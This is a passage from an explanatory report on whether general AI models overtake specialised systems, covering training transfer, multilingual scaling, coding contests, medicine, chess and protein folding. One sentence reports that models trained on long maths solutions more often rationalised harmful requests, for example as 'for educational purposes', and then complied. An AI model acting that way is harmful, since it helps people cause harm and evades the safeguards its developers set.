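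| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, reinforcement | 29.4 → 35.3 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 66.2 → 59.6 |

Science improved every time. The other two columns are harder to explain. Huan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning transfers well and supervised fine-tuning tends to cause forgetting, and their tests of more than 20 published models were consistent with this. But Ren and colleagues found that the weak transfer from supervised fine-tuning came partly from stopping training too soon. After one pass through their data, they saw a similar pattern. With more passes, several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above their starting values. The supervised run by Cheng, Huang and colleagues lasted only one and a half passes, which may be one reason it did so badly.

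Reinforcement learning also caused some forgetting, but which skills suffered depended on the model. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics as Qwen, Gemma's score for using software tools rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while Qwen's fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. In competitive programming, Gemma got worse and Qwen improved. Developers can't yet predict such side effects from the training data alone.

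Some of the changes probably reflect answer format more than skill. On ACPBench, a planning test, Huan and colleagues scored the untrained Qwen model at 10.7%, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues scored it at 54.3%. A rise from 10.7% to 65.4% after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that learning mathematics improves planning. The model may mostly have learned to format its answers as the marking program expected.

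There is better evidence that methods of working transfer. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The solutions contain a lot of trial and error and checking, but almost no subject knowledge. The model's score still rose from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming and from 44.1% to 53.0% in science. When the model was trained instead on short solutions of mixed quality to real mathematics problems, its programming score fell to 20.4%.

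Training on code also transferred to mathematics. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 14.7% to 60.3% after training on twenty thousand programming solutions. Training on mathematics itself raised the score to 66.0%, so specialised training had an advantage of less than six points.

Model size made a large difference to this kind of transfer. Trained on the same mathematics data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse, even at mathematics. The smaller model wrote long answers without learning to use the extra steps well.

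The same persistence also transferred to harmful requests, which the models complied with more often after training on long mathematical solutions. In 67.3% of its responses, the largest Qwen model produced reasoning that justified helping, for example that the request was "for educational purposes", and then helped, up from 6.3% before training.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute both gains and losses to the approaches a model chooses. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions and counted the distinct approaches. Reinforcement learning reduced the average from 3.24 to 2.66 per question. This narrowing helps on tasks where the favoured approaches work and hurts where the right approach has become rare.

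This narrowing also appears within mathematics. On one standard test, success on a single attempt rose from 73.0% to 87.1%, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell slightly, from 97.8% to 96.6%. The narrowing did not occur on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, where the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

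Transfer is weaker into some fields than others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took 3,000 problems from each of six fields and trained models on each field separately and on all six together. Mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other fields. Logic puzzles, predicting what a program will output and answering questions about tables improved little unless the training included them. The researchers suspect that the original model's training data contained much less material of these kinds. The pattern was similar at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, so a larger model did not make up for the lack of training in these fields.

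Smaller studies broadly agree. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), which used a 4-billion-parameter model, logic and puzzles again depended mainly on their own data. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on puzzles helped with mathematics but not with programming. Transfer can also be lopsided. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games improved by 21.8% at algebra but still played the games badly.

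The most useful result for choosing between a generalist and a specialist comes from Cheng, Hao and colleagues, who trained one model on all six fields. It matched or beat the single-field models on their own subjects. For each field, it trained on the same 3,000 problems as the specialist, plus 15,000 from the other fields, which did little harm. Training only on difficult mathematics was riskier. Compared with training on mixed difficulty, it raised the score on a competition test from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on a simple programming test from 82.3% to 73.1%.

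### What happens when developers add languages

Languages are convenient for measuring interference, because researchers can add them one at a time and test them all in the same way. For years researchers have reported a "curse of multilinguality", in which each language gets worse as a model of fixed size takes on more of them. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it in 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

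*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ/*N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ/*D*^β

*L* is the model's prediction error in one language, and *L*∞ is the part that no model could remove. *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of text in that language. The other symbols are constants the researchers estimated. The first fraction is the error due to the model's limited size. Its exponent φ was 0.11, so this error grows slowly as developers add languages. The second fraction is the error due to limited data. Its exponent ψ was −0.04, so the model needs slightly less text in each language because it also learns from the others.

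To cover four times as many languages without losing quality in any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language. Training computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so it rises to about 3.8 times the original. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would need 4 times the original. Sharing one model therefore reduces training computation by only about 4%, and the shared model is 1.4 times as large as each separate model, so every use of it requires running a larger network.

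The harm shrinks as models grow. The published figures imply that α is about 0.45, so a model with ten times the parameters suffers only about a third as much extra error from limited size. But the penalty never reaches zero, because at any size, quadrupling the number of languages raises this error as much as removing about 30% of the parameters. Applying the formula to today's largest models means extrapolating well beyond the 8 billion parameters that Longpre and colleagues tested.

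Other experiments show the same dependence on size. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), further training in more languages clearly hurt only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and only on one of two tasks. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), which studied models that read text as images, adding languages lowered scores even though each language kept the same amount of data. A larger multilingual model recovered the losses and beat a smaller English-only model in English. An English-only model of the larger size might have done better still, so this doesn't show that adding languages had stopped hurting performance in English.

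When a model's size is fixed, adding languages can sharply reduce its performance. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied converting informal spelling into standard spelling. Performance usually peaked at two or three languages and was about 40% lower at twelve, and more data did not prevent the drop. This seems to be a failure of training more than a mathematical necessity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Each doubling of the number of languages would require the same amount of extra space, although real models in the same study still got worse.

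The quality and balance of the data also matter. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They kept English at 40 billion tokens and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each language appeared in proportion to the text available, the error in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. When the researchers gave rare languages a larger share, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707. Most of the languages added in the proportional mixture contributed very little text, so the first result shows that adding them hardly hurts English, but not that the model serves 400 languages well.

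Cleaner training text in one language can improve a model's performance in others. *ÜberWeb* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports that improving the English data raised scores in 12 of 13 other languages, by an average of 3.9%, and improving the other languages' data raised English scores by 1.2%. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result. Larger models also transfer facts between languages better, but *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that the gains shrink as models grow.

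Longpre and colleagues also compared two ways of building a 2-billion-parameter model for a single language, training it from scratch and fine-tuning a multilingual model. Fine-tuning was better at first in all eight languages they tried, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. At this size, a developer with little text or computing power is better off starting from the multilingual model, while one with enough of both can do better with a single-language model trained from scratch.

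## How general models overtake systems built for one field

A general model may do slightly worse at each task than a specialist of the same size and age, but buyers rarely make that comparison. They compare the systems on sale, and in several fields this has led to the same sequence of events. Developers build a system for one field that beats every general system. A year or two later, someone releases a larger general model that matches it with little or no design for that field. The specialist's makers then have to find a new advantage, often by starting again from a newer general model.

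### The bitter lesson

The best-known explanation comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributed this to the exponential fall in the cost of computation. During a typical research project, the available computing power seems fixed, so the easiest way to improve a program is to add expert knowledge. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously, and the methods that can use the increase overtake the others. Built-in knowledge also makes a program more complicated, which can make it less able to use the extra power.

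Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through a massive number of possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, programs based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did far more computation. Computer vision researchers likewise gave up hand-designed features for networks that learn their own. Sutton concluded that developers should build in only the methods for making discoveries, chiefly search and learning, rather than what people have already discovered.

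Sutton selected his examples and did not count the cases in which expert knowledge won. As he acknowledged, modern vision networks still use some of that knowledge, such as the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in a picture. But the history shows how easily researchers mistake a temporary lead for a lasting one.

Sutton's lesson is about methods, so a company could follow it exactly and still build a machine as narrow as Deep Blue by applying a general learning method to data from one field. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore accept the lesson but distinguish knowledge of a field from focus on it. They say that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

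The bitter lesson implies that hand-written expertise will lose, but predicting that one model will win in every field requires a further premise. Either learning other fields must improve the model's performance in each one, or its developer must be able to spend so much more on computation than a specialist that the specialist's focus no longer matters.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky made of AlphaGo Zero

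The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing in the late 2000s, mainly about whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. The answer depended on what makes a system capable. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson said that most of the value of people's tools in industry, education and business lies in a great many specific ones, and relatively little in the most general. He expected intelligence to be the same. Yudkowsky thought a few general methods would account for most of a system's capability.

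In October 2017 DeepMind published the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and had learned from human experts' games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and trained on no human games. It played against itself, searching ahead from each position to find better moves than the network first suggested. Training then adjusted the network towards the moves chosen by the search, which made the next round of search stronger. After three days it played at a superhuman level, and it became the strongest version of the program so far.

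Yudkowsky read this as evidence against Hanson. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that DeepMind had discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and the program had improved. He understood Hanson to hold that the need for such accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains, and that a laboratory entering a new field would depend on specialised components from many other companies. He conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice.

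Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool with wide uses, like the standard methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, which had long beaten people at particular tasks. He argued that programmers usually solve problems by combining many such tools in complicated ways, so one more tool was weak evidence about what broad competence would take. He wanted to see how complex a broadly capable system turned out to be. In the AI Impacts interview, he accepted that AlphaGo was a sudden advance, but no more so than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He also recalled an analysis that found progress in Go was on trend after accounting for the computing power used.

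He proposed an experiment that could change his mind. Researchers would build systems with different architectures, put different amounts of effort into each, and measure how much of the performance came from the architecture. Developers should care about an architecture that made a system 10% better, but it would not transform the field. One that made the system a hundred times better could put one team far ahead of everybody else.

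Language models are better evidence about breadth than AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made much the same point about OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple, standard network and a great deal of computing power to beat many specialised algorithms without fine-tuning. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had been surprised by how little architectural complexity was needed.

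Yudkowsky was much closer to the truth about what engineers have to design by hand. Hanson's 2019 estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away also looks far too long. But Hanson's claim about the value of specific tools could still be partly right about what a network learns. Language models learn a huge number of specific facts and procedures from human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge. The many small tools may exist inside one model, where no company has to build or sell them separately.

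### Programming contests

OpenAI tested a hand-built specialised system against a later general model in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The company started with o1, a general model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It turned o1 into a specialised system, o1-ioi, to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

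First the engineers gave o1 more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. Then they designed a procedure for choosing which solutions to submit, since the rules allowed only 50 attempts per problem. It worked as follows:

1. Engineers split each problem into the subtasks that the judges would score separately, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model also wrote 256 test inputs per subtask, along with programs to check that the inputs were valid.
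3. Software grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs on all the test inputs, since these probably used equivalent solutions.
4. A scoring formula ranked the groups, using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failed tests. The engineers had tuned its weights on problems from earlier years.
5. The system submitted the best candidates in turn, starting with the hardest subtasks.

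OpenAI measured the benefit of each stage in simulated contests from CodeForces, a website that gives competitors a rating.

| System | CodeForces rating | Share of competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1,807 | 93% |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96% |
| The same, with the full selection procedure (o1-ioi) | 2,214 | 98% |
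| o3, a later general model | 2,724 | 99.8% |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating. More than half of that came from simply rejecting programs that failed the public tests, and only 122 points from more elaborate methods. The later model, o3, scored another 510 points higher without any of this specialisation.

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have earned an average of 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal, which shows that it could write good enough programs but often failed to select them.

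When OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, it scored 396 with 50 submissions. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow program that tried every possibility, then compared the results with those of its faster program.

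The comparison does not isolate the effect of generality. OpenAI used considerably more computation to train o3 than o1, and it did not try the hand-built procedure on o3, where it might still have raised the score. The company also did not publish how much of o3's training consisted of programming problems. But the result shows that a specialised procedure can lose most of its commercial value within one model generation, once customers can get a better result by switching models.

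The improvement also extended beyond contests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 without a specialised selection procedure. A company that had invested in the methods o1-ioi used for contests would have found little use for them in this work.

Other developers soon built similar systems around weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI that anyone can download. The system generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted candidates in turn, much as OpenAI had done with o1-ioi. It earned a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad, the first for an open-weight model.

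*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a longer process of specialisation. One model initially scored 130 points on the 2025 olympiad with a single attempt. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 280, and reinforcement learning to 291. After five rounds of revising its own solutions, the model scored 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. Specialised work can evidently make up for a weaker starting model. It is most valuable to developers who cannot or do not want to use the strongest general models.

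### Finance and translation

BloombergGPT is the standard example of a specialised model that a general one quickly overtook. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced that it had trained the 50-billion-parameter language model from scratch. Bloomberg used about 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from its own archives, and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat the open general models of the time on financial tests.

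OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year, Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan compared it with BloombergGPT on several tests. On linked questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial documents.

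OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size, but it almost certainly used far more computation than Bloomberg did. It had also trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, which helps with questions that take several steps. So the comparison is weak evidence about whether financial data is useful. A fairer test would have given GPT-4 Bloomberg's archives too. The comparison does show the risk of training a specialist from scratch, because Bloomberg's model could not benefit from the improvements that other companies were making to theirs.

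General models took longer to overtake dedicated systems in translation. Dedicated systems learn mainly from texts paired with their translations, and for decades no other kind of system came close to matching them. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual contest in which professional annotators mark the errors in each system's output. In 2024 the organisers compared the entrants with eight language models and four online translation services. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, was among the winners in nine of the 11 language pairs.

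Its strongest rivals were often specialised versions of other general models. The company Unbabel built Tower, which led that year's preliminary automatic ranking, by training Meta's general model Llama 3 further on translation. In 2025 annotators placed Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for most of the language pairs they judged, although a small translation model from the Chinese company Tencent had come first for nearly all pairs in the automatic ranking. The annotators' judgements are better evidence, because developers can tune a system to score well with the programs that produce automatic rankings.

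Older engines that learned only to translate have lost their lead in quality. Competition in translation now seems to be mainly between general models with different amounts of extra training.

### Medicine

General models have not won so clearly in medicine. The best-known specialised product is OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions and cites the medical literature. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, the number of clinicians using OpenEvidence rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. That month, two research groups compared it with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

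*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study that favoured general models. Eric Oermann and colleagues at the hospital system NYU Langone tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models won on 500 questions from two public benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench, with three AI models judging the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the benchmarks' answers in training, so the researchers added 100 real questions from physicians. The general models won again on these questions, with 12 physicians sharing the judging without knowing which system had written each answer.

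OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of concealing a conflict of interest, saying it had refused their request for access to its system for a competing product. Oermann stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests. The makers of UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study, since the researchers had published only some of the 100 questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved, considered the physicians' questions the most compelling part of the study, but noted that overall judgements tend to favour fluent, conversational answers.

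Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence and asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers in their own specialities, again without knowing the source. The answers came from OpenEvidence and from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all three with web search. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's lead was largest on the quality of its sources, where it scored +38.8.

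Many of these comparisons were close. Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude 38.1% of the time, and in much of the remainder they saw no difference. They also tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, so brevity may partly explain its last place. The researchers gave the general models few instructions on how to answer a clinician, and a hospital could easily add more.

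None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. To check for bias, the researchers separated physicians who had OpenEvidence accounts from those who did not. Both groups preferred OpenEvidence, but the preference was weaker among those without accounts. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy also shrank to +14.1 on questions from HealthBench.

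The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues point out that Oermann's group took its physicians' questions from a hospital's ChatGPT service, while their own came from OpenEvidence. This gave the winning side an advantage in both studies, because clinicians probably send each tool the questions they expect it to handle well. Both results could be correct for the kinds of questions that each winner usually receives.

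A newer comparison used questions from neither company. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, published in November, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models and two medical systems, OpenEvidence and the Chinese model Baichuan-M4. Physicians wrote 1,536 test items in Chinese, with weighted criteria for marking each answer. Each system's score was the share of the available points it earned, and a dangerous error cancelled all the points for that item.

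All ten systems correctly answered 311 to 318 of the 319 simple questions about medical guidelines. Their scores varied much more on written cases that stated the clinical question, and on real laboratory reports where the system had to identify the problem itself. The table shows the three highest overall scores.

| System | Written cases | Laboratory reports | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 (medical) | 0.658 | 0.374 | 0.563 |
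| OpenEvidence (medical) | 0.363 | 0.447 | 0.449 |
| Kimi-K3 (general) | 0.442 | 0.345 | 0.446 |

Medical systems took the first two places, but OpenEvidence finished only 0.003 ahead of Kimi-K3. OpenEvidence came first on laboratory reports and seventh on written cases, so even a medical system's performance can vary within medicine. Baichuan-M4 was the best at matching a laboratory report to the relevant evidence, a task that required naming a source, but the worst at recommending what to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the best recommendations but earned only 24.6% of the points for them.

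Zhao and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about all medical systems from two examples. They also had to use OpenEvidence through its website, while the other systems ran under fixed conditions. Still, the result suggests that general models had not overtaken every specialised medical system by the end of 2026.

OpenEvidence has meanwhile tried to extend its lead. In September 2026 it announced Darwin, a model for difficult cases and research. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Darwin was the first model to score 100% on MedQA. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the company used 660 questions, and the general model Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, which means it missed only two. Darwin also beat its general rivals on three other benchmarks in the company's own tests. So far only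 research and institutional partners can use Darwin.

### Computing power, training data and real use

In most of these contests the general model was larger and newer than the specialist, which makes it hard to tell how much generality contributed. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most of the medical models it tested did no better than several general ones. But the models also differed in scale and generation, so the paper does not conclude that medical fine-tuning is ineffective. *Medmarks* (2026), which compared 61 models on many medical tasks, has the same limitation. The most advanced general reasoning models did best overall, although Baichuan-M3, the predecessor of Baichuan-M4, was also near the top.

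MedGemma comes closer to a controlled experiment, because Google made it by giving medical training to its general model Gemma 3. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports only slight losses on general tests compared with Gemma models of the same size. MedGemma beat general models many times larger on some tasks involving medical images, but larger models often did better on other tasks. Specialising in a field therefore helps, but a developer with enough computing power can frequently outperform a specialised model with a larger general one. This seems harder to do with images than with text.

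This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' distinction more than their forecast. Focus helps when other things are equal, but in a market they rarely are. The developer of a general model can spread the cost of a huge training run over customers in every field, whereas a medical company that trains from scratch has to recover it from medicine alone. A specialist can avoid that expense by building on someone else's general model, and can rebuild on a better one when it appears.

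Models described as general may also have had a good deal of specialised training. Their developers train them heavily on programming, and OpenAI created HealthBench to measure how well models answer health questions. A general model trained on thousands of medical conversations has had much the same preparation as a specialised medical model, along with training for other work. When such a model wins, one broad product has displaced several narrow ones, but its developers may have put as much effort into medicine as the developers of specialised models did. Fields that no large developer trains for may see much smaller gains.

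Benchmarks also often differ from the work people use AI for. TechTarget reports that in a study of 271 million questions clinicians put to OpenEvidence, 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. About 70% of surgeons' questions were about subjects outside surgery. Feng and colleagues asked specialists to judge answers in their own fields, which is the best way to catch errors, but the people who ask the questions often lack that expertise, so they may need a fuller explanation and be less likely to notice a mistake.

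No comparison has yet shown which kind of system leads to better care. Ghassemi told Spichak that there was too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and asks a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

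## Chess, protein structure and weather as tests of purpose-built systems

In programming contests, finance and translation, general models overtook specialised systems within a few years. Purpose-built systems have kept their lead much longer in chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting. No general model working alone had caught up in chess or weather by the end of 2026, and there is no sign that one had in protein structure. In weather forecasting, one kind of specialised system did overtake another.

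### Chess

A chess engine takes in a position and returns a move. It combines search, which works out where each possible move could lead, with evaluation, which estimates how good the resulting positions are.

Searching every possible move would be far too slow. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each player, means examining 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million. Engines skip most of them with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose an engine has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that another move would let the opponent win its queen. It can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because this reply already makes it worse than the first. If an engine always examined the best moves first, it would need only about 2,450 positions to look four moves ahead.

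Deep Blue evaluated positions with a complicated formula its designers wrote by hand. Modern engines such as Stockfish use a small neural network instead. The network's inputs record which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few of them, so the engine can update the network's first layer without recalculating all of it. This makes the network fast enough for a desktop computer to evaluate millions of positions per second.

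A language model playing unaided reads the position as text and writes a move. It may reason at length first, but it can examine far fewer positions than a chess engine. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes language models as relying on pattern recognition, much as people do, to decide which moves to consider.

Until recently, language models were bad at chess. Of the models tested in *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 played better than the average chess.com user. By October 2026 the best models were strong club players. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen had each model play 32 games against engines of known strength and estimated its rating on the scale used by Lichess, another chess website.

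| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, examining 3,000 positions per move | 2,838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Stockfish, examining 1,000 positions per move | 2,597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| Stockfish, examining 100 positions per move | 2,085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |

If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

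expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Stockfish at 3,000 positions per move should therefore score about 97.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It examines 3,000 positions in a few thousandths of a second, so these ratings greatly understate an engine's lead in a normal game. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a second-hand compilation, gives Stockfish a rating of 3,653 on a list where engines mostly play each other. That list uses a different scale, so subtracting a language model's rating from that figure would be misleading, but the gap is clearly enormous.

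Newer models have not obviously narrowed the gap with chess engines. On chessbenchllm, an anonymous online ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon led the general models in mid-November 2026 with a rating of 2,243, compared with 1,996 for GPT-6 Astra and 1,867 for Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games at the rated setting, and its true rating could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2,040 to 2,450. The ranking's figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is close to the one Bhaskar and colleagues report, but its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is almost 500 points lower than theirs. Both sources place every general model far below a good engine.

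General models also cost far more to run than chess engines. Bhaskar and colleagues report that a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15, which is nearly 40 cents a move if the game lasts 40 moves. With electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a desktop computer drawing 100 watts can run Stockfish for one second on about 0.0004 cents of power, roughly 90,000 times less. General models can be much cheaper. On chessbenchllm, the setting that put Gemini 4 Carbon in the lead cost 35 cents a game, but that is still about 2,000 times the cost of the engine's electricity.

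Similar costs arise in other games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 39 general models against each other in ten games for a total of $1.4 million. In Lines of Action, a board game in which players try to connect all their pieces, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 32,190 tokens, or 31.5 cents, per turn. Mathematicians and programmers have worked out the result of perfect play in two of the ten games, checkers and Four in a Row, and a program can play them without ever making a losing mistake, so general models can at best equal it.

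In chess, much of the gap between general and specialised systems comes from training. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama language model trained on chess that reached an estimated rating of 2,630, slightly below the 2,682 of a network Google DeepMind designed for the game. So a language model's basic design does not prevent it from playing at grandmaster level, but developers of general models have little commercial reason to train them on millions of chess positions.

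Some progress in chess seems almost accidental. On chessbenchllm, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a small OpenAI model from 2023, is rated 1,643, but GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, does not get above 523 at any setting. GPT-5.5 is far more capable at most other things, so a buyer cannot assume that a better general model will play better chess.

Bhaskar and colleagues combined the two kinds of system. They connected a general language model with 3 billion parameters to the chess network Leela, adding layers that let the language model read Leela's internal features. They first trained it to answer simple questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check, and then trained it on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations of moves, after which its rating was 1,782. Seven more rounds of training followed. In each, the model analysed the positions that its top-ranked moves would lead to, and another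 language model merged these analyses into one explanation. The researchers then trained the model on the merged explanations that improved on its original analysis. The final version, called QUEEN, had a rating of 2,697.

The chess network was essential. Replacing it with a written list of the pieces and their squares cut the rating after the initial training from 1,782 to about 514. But in 1,000 positions with several good options, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying Leela's moves.

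General models remain better at talking about chess. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61 for its use of chess concepts, compared with 2.76 for QUEEN. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, which may have raised its score. But Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN sometimes describes tactics that are not on the board. A student might therefore learn more from a weaker player that explains its moves well.

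### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists and drug designers want to know this shape because it largely determines what the protein does. Measuring it with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. According to Fortune (2026), this solved a 50-year challenge in biochemistry and won John Jumper and Demis Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

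AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020, first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences so that matching positions fall in the same column. The alignment gives clues about the protein's shape, because if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often requires a change in the other. A larger amino acid at position 20, for example, may leave room only for a smaller one at position 85. When two columns keep changing together across thousands of species, the two positions are probably close in space, even if they are far apart on the chain.

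The network then passes information back and forth between the lined-up sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions. It checks the pairs against each other, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. It then places each amino acid in space and calculates the coordinates of the atoms. It refines the result by feeding it back through the network several times, and gives a confidence score for every position. AlphaFold can also use the known structure of a similar protein as a template.

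AlphaFold learned how sequences relate to shapes mainly from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and published over five decades. Few fields have a comparable dataset. Biologists also hold a regular contest called CASP, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was just under 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

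Goldfeder and colleagues call AlphaFold an archetypal example of what specialisation can achieve, crediting both its training on one task and its design. It is a strong example, but it does not isolate the benefit of focus, because the systems AlphaFold beat in 2020 were also built to predict protein structure. Measuring that benefit would require training a broad model on the same sequences and structures, with a similar amount of computation, and comparing the two.

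AlphaFold's successors cover more of biology. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and the small molecules used as drugs, and predicts how they fit together. It relies less than its predecessor on related sequences and produces coordinates by diffusion, the method behind many image generators, in which a network starts with random noise and removes it step by step. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and their partners released in 2025 for anyone to download, also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein.

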